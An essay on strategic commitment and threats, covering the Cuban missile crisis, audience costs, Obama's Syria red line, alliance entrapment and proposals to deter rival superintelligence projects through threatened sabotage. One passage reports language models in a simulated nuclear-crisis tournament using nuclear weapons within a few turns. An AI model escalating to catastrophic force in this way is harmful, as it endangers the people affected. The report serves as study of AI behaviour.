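- Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and General Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points without Kennedy's knowledge.

These events made the crisis more dangerous, but not all of them could have put pressure on anyone. The US Navy did not know that the submarine had a nuclear torpedo, and the story became public only in 2002, so any risk the torpedo added gave the Soviet side no bargaining power. The bombers, by contrast, flew where Soviet radar could pick them up, and Khrushchev protested.

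Misjudgement started the crisis and then prolonged it. Khrushchev expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place. The Americans did not know that the Soviet leadership had decided on 22 October, before Kennedy's broadcast, not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was ready to withdraw the missiles in exchange for an American promise not to invade Cuba, but it had also agreed to "look around" for something better, and the two most dangerous days of the crisis came while it did so.

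Kennedy also made it easier for Khrushchev to yield. He offered to promise not to invade Cuba and, in secret, to remove American missiles from Turkey within months. Under the first condition, halving the target's loss from yielding from 10 to 5 would halve the risk needed to make it yield, from 0.10 to 0.05, so a side that can offer concessions needs to create less risk to get its way. How much the offer about Turkey mattered is uncertain, because Khrushchev seems to have decided to back down before he received it.

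The side making the threat must also be able to remove the danger once the other side complies. Dixit and colleagues think this could have been a problem in 1962. LeMay still wanted to attack after Khrushchev had announced the withdrawal, and if the Soviet leaders had expected that Kennedy couldn't restrain him, they would have had nothing to gain by giving in.

### When the chance comes from people

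A submarine captain or a bomber crew can bring war closer, but somebody usually still has to decide to fight it. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott centre their criticism of Schelling's theory on this point. They argue that the theory "discounts humans" because it seems to require leaders to lose the power to choose. Unless someone has built an automatic doomsday machine, a leader must still choose to use nuclear weapons, even after an accident, and the other side cannot be sure that he will choose calmly.

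They name three sources of risk. The first is accidents, to which a leader may overreact. The second is limited self-control, since people differ in how well they manage anger, fear or humiliation. The third is the difficulty of controlling others. A subordinate or an ally may do something provocative, and the opposing leader has to guess whether the other side's leadership intended it. After the Soviet missile brought down the U-2, for example, Kennedy had to decide how to respond without knowing that Moscow had not ordered it.

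The political scientist Robert Powell took the opposite view. He argued that if both sides can retaliate after any attack, and leaders stay in control, a rational leader who begins with a limited strike will keep it limited. Escalating to all-out war would be irrational, and if such escalation is implausible, a limited strike leaves nothing to chance. Pauly and McDermott agree that escalation would be irrational but think it is plausible, because leaders under great stress do not always weigh costs and benefits.

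Schelling's critics have the stronger argument, though they are a little hard on him. *The Strategy of Conflict* does mention panic and the limits of what officials can handle intellectually and emotionally in a crisis. An essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine draws a similar distinction, saying that "accidents do not cause war" but can trigger the decisions that do. It concludes that governments need to constrain those decisions as well as prevent accidents.

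The psychological account also makes the two conditions on *q* harder to apply. A threatener who relies on emotion cannot set the risk at 12 per cent, because he cannot know how angry or frightened the other leader will become, or how well he himself will cope. Pressure may also change *t*. A leader who would have accepted a quiet demand may refuse a humiliating one, so increasing the danger can make the other side less likely to yield.

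Experiments with AI models also provide a counterexample to the idea that two sides who believe each other's threats will leave each other alone. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between language models. Two copies of Claude, the pair with the highest mutual credibility, used nuclear weapons on turn 4, and one side had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, used them on turn 6 but played for 40 turns. However, two copies of Gemini, which had low credibility, used them on turn 1. The tournament had too few pairings, and its results were too mixed, to establish that credibility speeds up escalation.

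### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some strategists now want to apply deterrence to the development of AI. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), which they think could let one state dominate the rest.

Fear of a shared disaster may restrain states less here than it does with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes the contrast. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, and *D* the attacker's loss if it doesn't. Ignoring the cost of the attack itself, striking is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds (1 − *π*)*D*/*π*. With *D* = 200, that value must exceed 200 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 1,800 if it has one chance in ten. A state that holds back is also reasonably safe, because its ability to retaliate deters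 the other side.

A state that stays out of a race to build AI that surpasses humans does not protect itself by doing so. If its rival succeeds, the rival will dominate it, and if the rival builds the system but loses control of it, both states will suffer. On these assumptions, a state may race even though it thinks the race could end in catastrophe, because staying out would not prevent the catastrophe.

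The best-known proposal for changing this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, states would watch each other's most advanced AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that looked like a bid for sole control of superintelligence. Sabotage would range from cyberattacks on a data centre to missile strikes.

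The three expect something like this to happen anyway, since no great power would let a rival gain permanent supremacy. To make it less dangerous, they recommend that states discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, begin with milder measures, allow inspections, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction recalls mutual assured destruction, but a state that sabotages a rival's AI project does so to stop the project, not to take revenge. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares such sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would want to disable the project even if it had made no threat, so announcing the sabotage in advance would be what Schelling calls a warning. That makes sabotage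 more credible than nuclear war. The shared risk comes from escalation, because the victim may retaliate and neither side can be sure where the exchange would stop.

Critics have asked whether such a warning would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, argue that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. By the first condition on *q*, a state that loses as much by yielding as by being punished will not yield unless punishment is practically certain. Under the proposal, states could tie the threat to one especially dangerous method. A state could then comply by giving up that method and keeping the rest of its programme, so it would lose less by yielding. Sabotage could also delay a project that the threat failed to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state would have to spend heavily to protect its project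 from attack, which would also slow it down.

### Red lines

The method they have in mind is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and build their own successors. They propose it as a red line, an act that would justify sabotage. It is a better candidate than a vague term such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks). They also say that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without specifying the threshold, and rivals seem unwilling to test it.

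That comparison is limited because a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, while AI research can become autonomous gradually inside a company's computers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. If AI does most of the research while people approve the main decisions, one government could think the other had crossed the line, and the other could sincerely disagree.

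Governments may not have much time to settle the matter. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections, and that better monitoring would let states agree on earlier red lines if necessary. The speed matters because a government with only a few days to act would have to choose between attacking on a suspicion and doing nothing.

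### Poor visibility and escalation

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often be wrong about each other's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and can't be photographed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. A state might also mistake chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service as evidence of a bid for superintelligence.

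A missed breakthrough could leave one side dominant, and a false alarm could start a conflict. Each side also knows that the other might attack on a false alarm, which gives it a reason to attack first. Closer spying would reduce these errors, but spies could also steal the technology, and each government would have reason to suspect the other's spies of doing so.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede most of this, but they reply that a race to superintelligence would cause these problems with or without their proposal, and that inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. How convincing this is depends on what states would do without the proposal. If they would sabotage threatening projects anyway, they are better off discussing it first. If they would mostly tolerate each other's projects, a declared policy of sabotage would lead them to attack over intelligence errors that might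 otherwise have been harmless. No comparable race has happened, so the claim that states would sabotage by default rests on reasoning about incentives.

The critics worry about escalation for the same reason. An attack based on poor intelligence might destroy a harmless project and still provoke retaliation. The proposal tries to limit this risk by beginning with small measures. Dixit and colleagues draw similar advice from the Cuban missile crisis, which is to start small, raise the risk gradually and watch for signs of losing control. In 1962, though, each side could see ships stopping or sailing on. A government whose data centre had failed might not know whether the cause was sabotage or an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if the victim can't identify the attacker. That is true of the damage itself, but a small attack can't serve as a signal to stop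 unless the victim recognises it as an attack and understands what provoked it.

In work published in 2026, Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. This could make the balance of power still harder to judge, so two states could go to war each believing that it would win. Rendall and colleagues also discuss the fear that superintelligence could locate an enemy's submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat both, but even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make a government quicker to shoot in a crisis.

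Political language has hardened too. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The same month, China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky 2026, *We’re all going to die?*). Calling a rival's AI dangerous does not specify what would provoke an attack, and it may lead each side to expect the worst.

Gunitsky, a political scientist, also warns against treating estimates of AI catastrophe like lottery odds, since there are no past cases to calculate them from. The same caution applies to *q* and *t* in a sabotage crisis. With the figures used earlier, a threat goes from worthwhile to harmful as *t* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and nobody can estimate a rival government's determination to build superintelligence that precisely. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build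 it. If they are right, a threat of sabotage would prevent little now and might persuade China that the race has already begun.

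## When a threat fails

Schelling's householder threatens to shoot a trespasser. If the trespasser ignores him, the householder must either shoot a man he would rather not shoot or let everyone see that he didn't mean it. If he had made no threat, he could have let the trespasser go and lost nothing.

### The commitment trap

Sagan (2000) calls this predicament a "commitment trap" in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*. The United States had ruled out using chemical and biological weapons itself, so in the 1990s American officials warned that the response to an attack with them would be "absolutely overwhelming", and deliberately left open whether it would be nuclear. Many critics thought nobody would believe such a nuclear threat. Sagan thinks it is believable, for a reason that should worry the president who makes it.

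An adversary can judge most of what matters before hearing any threat. It can estimate how much the United States has at stake, how much launching a nuclear strike would hurt American interests, how legitimate the strike would look, and whether the president is generally tough. A threat shouldn't change those estimates much, since every leader wants to appear determined, but it does make failing to follow through more damaging to the president at home and abroad. The threat deters because it makes holding back harder, which also makes nuclear retaliation more likely if the adversary attacks anyway.

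Sagan doesn't put numbers on this. The invented ones below show how a threat can work fairly well and still be a mistake.

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a chemical attack | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of nuclear retaliation if attacked | 10% | 60% |
| Overall chance of nuclear retaliation | 1% | 3% |
| Average loss, if an attack costs 10 and retaliation a further 40 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The threat halves the chance of an attack but triples the chance that the president uses nuclear weapons. It would be worth making only if it cut the chance of an attack to about 4 per cent.

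Sagan's main historical case is Kennedy. In September 1962 Kennedy said that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba, and that the United States "would act". The statements were vague, but he felt bound by them when the missiles turned up. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers. He thought that doing nothing, after saying he wouldn't allow the missiles, would increase the danger. On 22 October he announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. This pledge would have pushed him towards all-out war even if a local officer had fired without orders.

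Kennedy's remark is good evidence of how he saw his position, but we can't infer from it what he would have done if he had said nothing in September, because the missiles would have alarmed Americans anyway.

Vagueness gives only limited protection, partly because governments find it hard to maintain. In 1998 the head of US Strategic Command told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. Newspapers reported this as official policy, though it went further than the policy did. A bluff can also make the next threat more dangerous. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers revealed in their memoirs that they had ruled out nuclear retaliation against Iraq in 1991, while letting Iraq think otherwise. Sagan expects later presidents to speak more plainly to avoid seeming to bluff too.

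The 1991 case is also weak evidence that the threat worked. Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons, and Iraqi officials later attributed this to fear of nuclear retaliation. But in his letter to Saddam Hussein, Bush had also warned against terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq went ahead with both. Saddam may have feared for his own position, which Washington had threatened more directly, but preferred to say that he had spared his people a nuclear attack.

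A threat can fail even when the target believes it. It may come after the target has decided to act, as Kennedy's did. The target may keep its attack small enough to stay below the threshold for retaliation, or hope that nobody will trace it. A threat can also make an accidental attack more likely, because a leader who fears a sudden nuclear strike on his capital may let officers in the field fire on their own authority, as Saddam seems to have done. Sagan recommends threatening a devastating conventional response instead of a nuclear one, since a president would be much more willing to carry it out.

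### Is it rational to carry out a failed threat?

Philosophers took up the same problem during the Cold War. Suppose a threat has a 90 per cent chance of working, and success would leave its maker 10 better off than if he had said nothing. If the other side defies him, he loses 50 by carrying out the threat and 5 by backing down. Others can tell whether he is sincere, so bluffing is useless. If he really would carry out the threat, making it gains him 4 on average, which is better than staying silent. But once the other side has defied him, should he still carry it out, even though he would lose less by backing down?

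David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that he should. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is rational to adopt the plan with the best expected result, which here is the plan that includes the threat.
2. Adopting that plan means sincerely intending to carry out the threat if the other side defies it.
3. If it was rational to adopt a plan, and nothing has happened that the planner hadn't allowed for, it is rational to follow the plan.
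4. So it is rational to carry out the threat after it has failed.

The dispute is mostly about the third premise. In its favour, Gauthier can say that defiance was no surprise, since the planner had given it a one in ten chance. People who reconsider at every step also can't make sincere threats of this kind, so they get worse results on average. Gauthier thinks it would be odd to call their way of choosing the rational one.

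Gregory Kavka tested this idea in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. You may not arrange a penalty for failing to drink, or have somebody hypnotise you.

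By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, so drinking the toxin can only make you ill. You know this tonight, so Kavka doubts that you can form the intention to drink it. You have an excellent reason to want the intention but no reason to drink. If he is right, the third premise is false. That would also explain why a clear-headed person can't make a threat sincere just by deciding to, and needs one of Schelling's devices, such as a bet or an agent with fixed instructions.

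Derek Parfit objects more directly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two self-interested people who share an island and can each see what the other is disposed to do. One has turned himself into a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when it hurts him. He makes the other work as his slave by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. This change is rational for the slave because once the bomber sees it, he has nothing to gain from threatening him.

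Then the bomber forgets for a moment and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows he means it but refuses anyway, and they both die. Parfit agrees that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but denies that the refusal was rational, since it was disastrous for both of them and good for nobody. The bomber's act is no more rational, even if becoming a threat-fulfiller had served him well until then.

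Gauthier later conceded much of what was in dispute. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he added the test that it is rational to follow through on a plan only if you will end up better off than if you had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day of illness is better than neither, so Gauthier still thinks you should drink. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because in the example above it leaves the person who made the threat 50 worse off than if he had never made it.

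Parfit and Kavka have the stronger argument about a single threat that would be very damaging to carry out. The case is less clear for someone who makes many small threats. Nine successes that gain 10 each would outweigh one failure that loses 50, and following through once may make the next nine threats work. But that reason for following through concerns future benefits, and nobody in the dispute denies that such reasons count. Its strength depends on how much people really lose by backing down.

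### What leaders lose by backing down

In the same example, if backing down from a public threat added more than 45 to the threatener's loss, carrying out the threat would become the smaller loss. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of crises on what he called audience costs, the political or reputational damage a leader suffers by making a public threat and then backing down.

In Fearon's 1994 model, two governments in a crisis can escalate, back down or attack. The longer the crisis goes on, the more each would lose by backing down, until eventually one of them would rather fight. If the other sees this in time, it gives way. If both reach that point before either gives way, they go to war. Leaders who aren't prepared to fight should avoid escalating, so escalation is some evidence that a leader is prepared to fight. Fearon also suggested that democratic leaders could make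 more credible threats, because voters can remove them from office. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that this was a working hypothesis and not a result of the model, which assumes that leaders lose by backing down.

In 1997 Fearon compared this way of tying one's hands with sinking costs, which means paying for something in advance, such as moving an army to the border. The move costs the same whether or not the government later backs down. Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands, although doing so brings a greater risk of war.

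Experimenters have tested for the penalty by asking people about hypothetical presidents. In the best-known study, published in 2007, Michael Tomz had American adults read about one country invading another. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to push the invaders back but then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second version, and people who disapproved often mentioned inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence.

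A sixteen-point penalty would matter to any politician, but it isn't clear what people were punishing. The president had threatened war and then broken his word, and people may have objected to either. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) separates the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for making the threat at all, which it calls a belligerence cost. It concludes that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency. Which penalty is larger also depends on the audience, since hawks tend to object to the retreat and doves to the threat.

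The inconsistency cost falls only on leaders who back down, so it gives a leader who has made a threat a reason to carry it out. He incurs the belligerence cost by making the threat, whether or not he follows through, so that cost may discourage him from making threats but doesn't help bind him to one.

*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) also questions whether the earlier surveys measured concern for the nation's reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, in Duck of Minerva, describes a political scientist's work with Nicholas Sambanis in which people cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about the nation's reputation. If so, a leader who can show that backing down was sensible may lose little. *Trade Rage* finds that Americans penalise a president for threatening tariffs but generally support backing down.

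### Looking for the penalty in real crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that audience costs mattered much. They looked especially for a case in which the public opposed military action but still punished the leader for not carrying out a threat to take it, and found no clear one. Voters seemed to care about the policy and about national honour, whether or not the leader had made a threat.

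Leaders also left themselves ways out. They kept threats vague, and they could justify a retreat by saying that circumstances had changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union wasn't sending fighter aircraft there. In a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, the penalty for backing down shrank greatly when the president could point to new information.

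One objection is that the penalty for backing down may be hard to observe where it is strongest. Leaders who fear it will make only the threats they expect to succeed or are willing to carry out, so they will seldom be punished. Snyder and Borghard accept that this happens but think the objection relies on it too heavily. Leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and we can check what happened to them. According to Snyder and Borghard, the British public did not punish its government for backing down over Suez in 1956. President Carter did suffer politically over the American hostages in Iran, but it is hard to separate anger at an empty threat from anger that the hostages were still being held.

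*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates each country's audience costs from its behaviour in actual disputes. Higher audience costs make a country more willing to start a dispute, because it can then stand firm. They also discourage others from challenging it, and the estimates imply that higher costs would make the world more peaceful overall. The estimates support the theory only if states behave roughly as the model assumes, which is much of what the historians doubt.

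In 2012, after studying about a dozen crises between great powers, the historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a conclusion close to Snyder and Borghard's. He argued that democratic leaders mostly avoid binding themselves, and that opponents take little notice when they do. Slantchev replied that these claims are in tension, because leaders have no need to avoid public threats that don't bind them, and opponents would be foolish to ignore threats that do. He also cited one of Trachtenberg's own cases, the 1911 crisis over Morocco, in which the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling and the government faced a severe backlash at home when it settled for less.

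But both of Trachtenberg's claims could be true if leaders overestimate the penalty. Kennedy felt bound by two vague sentences. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian governments rarely understand how a democratic leader's threats expose him to a penalty at home if he backs down. A public threat might then bind the leader who makes it without impressing its target.

### The red line in Syria

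When a reporter asked President Obama about Syria's chemical weapons on 20 August 2012, he said that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" moving around or being used would be a red line for the United States and would change his calculus. He didn't say what he would do. In June 2013 his administration concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons on a small scale, and responded by promising the rebels more help. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count.

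Obama announced on 31 August that he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first. Britain's parliament had just voted against taking part, most Americans were opposed, and Congress seemed likely to refuse. Then Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over its chemical weapons, and Russia took up the idea. By 14 September the United States and Russia had a plan for destroying the weapons, and Obama never ordered the strike.

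Critics say the threat proved empty. Syria had openly crossed the line and suffered no military punishment, and the French, who had been preparing to join the attack, felt abandoned. Syria also kept some of its chemical capability. International investigators later blamed its government for chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack in April 2017. President Trump ordered a missile strike in response to the sarin attack. Some critics add that American weakness over Syria encouraged Russia to seize Crimea in 2014. That claim relies more on the order of events than on evidence of Russian leaders' thinking, and Russia had strong reasons of its own for acting in Ukraine.

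Obama's defenders answer that the threat achieved more than the strike would have. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and materials, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. A limited air attack could not have removed them. Obama told Jeffrey Goldberg of *The Atlantic* in 2016 that bombing someone to prove you are willing to do it is "just about the worst reason to use force".

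I think the readings are easier to reconcile if we treat the threat as two threats. The first was meant to stop Syria from using chemical weapons, and it failed, first in small attacks and then in a large one. The later threat of an imminent strike seems to have worked in part, although Obama had made it less certain by turning to Congress. Neither result is much evidence that voters hold leaders to their word. In a Pew Research Center poll that September, 67 per cent of Americans approved of Obama's decision to delay the strikes and try diplomacy. They hadn't wanted the strikes, so Snyder and Borghard would have predicted their approval.

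The August 2012 remark still did harm. It shifted the question from whether bombing would help Syria to whether the president would keep his word, and it brought him close to ordering an attack that he doubted was wise. He had to find a way out in public while allies were already preparing, and he was lucky that Russia offered him one.

### Do states really tie their hands?

The political scientist Dan Reiter thinks governments avoid threats of this kind. In *Untied Hands* (2025), a summary of his book of the same name, he argues that states prefer to keep the freedom to stay out of the wrong war, even if this makes their threats less credible.

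Reiter's evidence covers most of the devices that Schelling described. According to his *Introduction* (2025) to the book, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible wording that lets members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe to serve as trip wires. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called a doomsday machine, did not give computers the power to start a nuclear war. Reiter also checked two datasets on attempts at coercion involving nuclear-armed states and found no clear case in which brinkmanship succeeded, though the Cuban missile crisis is a partial exception. States that want to look serious are more likely to sink costs than to bind themselves, because sinking costs leaves them free to change their minds.

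Reiter argues that leaders rarely tie their own hands, and that when they do, they bind themselves as little as they can. He thinks they avoid some of these devices because the devices would work. Gleditsch, a political scientist who wrote a favourable note on the book, adds that the lack of clear cases of leaders punished for not escalating should make people suspicious of the theory of hand-tying.

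The argument is persuasive about what leaders intend, but less so about how safe they are. Reiter calls the risk of accidental war in a crisis trivial, partly because such a war has almost never happened since 1945. But if there had been thirty serious crises, each with a 2 per cent chance of accidental war, there would still be about a 55 per cent chance that none of them led to one. A clean record therefore doesn't rule out a risk of that size, and the submarine and the stray U-2 of October 1962 suggest that the risk was not zero.

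The best reply is that people can tie their hands without meaning to. Kennedy did not set out to commit himself in September 1962, and Obama was answering a question at a press conference. Reiter himself treats President Johnson as an exception, because Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged him to defend South Vietnam, although the treaty left him plenty of room to stay out. That belief led to one of the most costly American wars of the century. Leaders who generally prefer flexibility can still discover too late that they have given it up, or wrongly believe that they have.

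### Before issuing an ultimatum

An ultimatum is hard to get right because its benefit and its danger both come from the harm its maker would suffer by backing down. If that harm would be small, announcing the ultimatum in public adds little to its credibility. The prospect of serious harm may help persuade the other side, but it also puts the maker under heavy pressure to act if they still refuse.

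The evidence on audience costs suggests that the penalty for backing down is usually smaller than leaders fear, at least when their own public didn't want the fight. This is reassuring for a leader who regrets a threat, but it is also a reason to expect less from making one publicly, particularly if the other side won't notice or understand what the leader has put at stake.

If someone making a threat would want to act after being defied, he is giving a warning, as the Defense Department may have been when it set Anthropic a deadline, and he can state it plainly. If he would not, he should compare the ultimatum with something milder that he would be willing to do, as Sagan suggests, or make the demand in private, which is less humiliating for him if the other side refuses and for them if they accept. He should also decide beforehand who may speak for him. Kennedy and Obama each got into difficulty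 with a sentence or two when they had not decided to fight.

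## Commitments that others can exploit

A commitment can also backfire when its maker keeps it and nobody doubts it. Such a commitment is exploitable if others can predict it and profit by planning around it. Schelling's householder wants the trespasser to know that he will shoot, but a shopkeeper who has sworn never to call the police has reason to hide this from local thieves.

### Cooperating whatever the other side does

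In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both cheat if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly, each may cooperate for fear that the other will retaliate in the next round. If one player has bound himself to cooperate in every round, a selfish opponent has no retaliation to fear, so he cheats every time, getting 5 per round and leaving the first player with 0.

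The usual remedy is reciprocity. Tit for tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. With these payoffs, nobody can gain by cheating a tit-for-tat player as long as the chance of another round is at least two in three. If the game will probably end soon, the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter cheating.

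Reciprocity can also lower both players' payoffs when they make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players cheats by accident, or wrongly appears to have cheated, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. A player can break the cycle by sometimes forgiving, but in a very long game, an opponent can exploit anyone who forgives more than one offence in three.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

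A promise of help can make the person who expects it careless. The economist James Buchanan analysed this in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* sets out Buchanan's main version with payoffs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), listing the Samaritan's payoff first.

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
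| Samaritan doesn't help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does. Helping gives him a payoff of 4 rather than 2 if the recipient works, and 3 rather than 1 if the recipient works less. The recipient knows the Samaritan will help even without a promise, so he works less, which gives him 4 instead of 3 and leaves the Samaritan with 3 instead of 4.

Moving first doesn't help the Samaritan either. If he gives first, the recipient still slacks, and if he waits, the recipient slacks because he expects help. The Samaritan needs a rule that he will help only those who work. The recipient would then get 3 for working and 1 for slacking, so he would work. But if the recipient slacks anyway, the Samaritan loses 2 by refusing to help him, which makes the rule a threat in Schelling's sense. Buchanan's answer was to hand the decision to an agent with fixed instructions.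 But a strict agent will also turn away people who break the conditions through illness or bad luck.

In a second version, the Samaritan wants to help only if the recipient isn't working. Sescon points out that this game has the same structure as Chicken. Either the recipient works and gets no help, or he doesn't work and the Samaritan supports him. Each wants the other to give way.

The Samaritan's dilemma arises when help replaces the recipient's own effort, but not all help does. In Sescon's example, a farming household that works four hours a day cuts back to two if it receives more food than it lacks. If it has spare land and receives a tractor and training, it works eight. According to *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, the dilemma also requires the Samaritan to dislike helping someone who gives nothing back. Altruism alone doesn't produce it, because someone who cares only that the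 recipient is fed has no reason to object to the reduced effort.

### Allies who take more risks

A government that promises to defend another can be in the Samaritan's position. In 1984 the political scientist Glenn Snyder called this danger entrapment, meaning being dragged into a war over an ally's interests that one doesn't share. He contrasted it with abandonment, in which an ally doesn't help when needed. Firm promises reduce the ally's fear of abandonment but make entrapment more likely. The standard example is Germany's assurance to Austria-Hungary in July 1914 that it would support whatever Austria decided to do about Serbia.

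Brett Benson, another political scientist, treats this as moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Suppose an ally can accept a settlement with its neighbour or press for more. If it presses, there is an even chance that the neighbour concedes, in which case the ally gains 6, and an even chance of war. In a war, the ally loses 20 if it fights alone but only 4 if its protector joins in. On average, the ally therefore loses 7 by pressing without protection and gains 1 by pressing with it. A certain promise of help makes a cautious ally reckless, and the protector then has an even chance of fighting a war it didn't want.

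One remedy is to attach conditions. When the US Senate approved the defence treaty with South Korea, whose president wanted to reunify the country by force, it stated that America had to help only against an external armed attack. In 1954 Washington also got Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan to agree not to use force without American consent, except in emergency self-defence. Conditions work only if the protector can tell who started the fighting, which the two sides often dispute. An adversary may also try to provoke an ally into breaking the conditions.

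Benson argues that when the protector can't observe this well, it may do better to leave its help uncertain. In the example, the ally presses only if it thinks the chance of help is above 87.5 per cent. Suppose the neighbour would gain 10 by attacking if the protector stayed out and lose 30 if the protector joined in. The neighbour then attacks only if it thinks the chance of help is below 25 per cent. If both think the chance is between 25 and 87.5 per cent, the ally doesn't press and the neighbour doesn't attack.

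However, if the neighbour would gain 270 from a successful attack, the chance of help must exceed 90 per cent to deter it, and no level of uncertainty will both deter the neighbour and restrain the ally. Ambiguity also lets each side interpret the commitment in its own favour. If the ally puts the chance of help at 95 per cent and the neighbour puts it at 20, the protector has encouraged both of them.

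### Does ambiguity work?

American policy towards Taiwan is the best-known case. Since 1979 the United States has had no treaty obligation to defend the island, but it sells Taiwan weapons and has declared by law that an attempt to settle its future by force would be of "grave concern". The policy is meant to deter both a Chinese invasion and a formal declaration of independence by Taiwan, and neither has happened. But an invasion across the strait would be difficult and damaging for China in any case, so the peace doesn't prove that the ambiguity worked.

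The evidence that the policy restrains Taiwan is slightly better. In December 2003 President George W. Bush publicly criticised the Taiwanese president, Chen Shui-bian, for seeming willing to change the status quo unilaterally. Chen went ahead with a referendum in March 2004 but softened its questions. This suggests that American displeasure had some influence, but Bush achieved it by temporarily being less ambiguous.

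Broader studies suggest that entrapment is rare. The political scientist Michael Beckley examined American military disputes from 1948 to 2010 and found only five in which an alliance had arguably drawn in the United States, which had other motives even in those cases. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that states with defensive allies were less likely to face a challenge.

Together these findings suggest that flexible alliances can deter without often trapping the protector. They are much weaker evidence about whether firm promises would do worse. If Reiter is right that every alliance treaty since 1945 lets members stay out of a war, researchers have no rigid postwar treaties to compare with the flexible ones. Governments also probably give their vaguest promises to the allies they trust least, which would make ambiguity look less effective than it is.

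### Conduct just short of the line

Salami tactics involve taking what you want in slices too thin to provoke a response. Schelling joked that a child must have invented them. A child who is told not to go into the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water, and wades a little way. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

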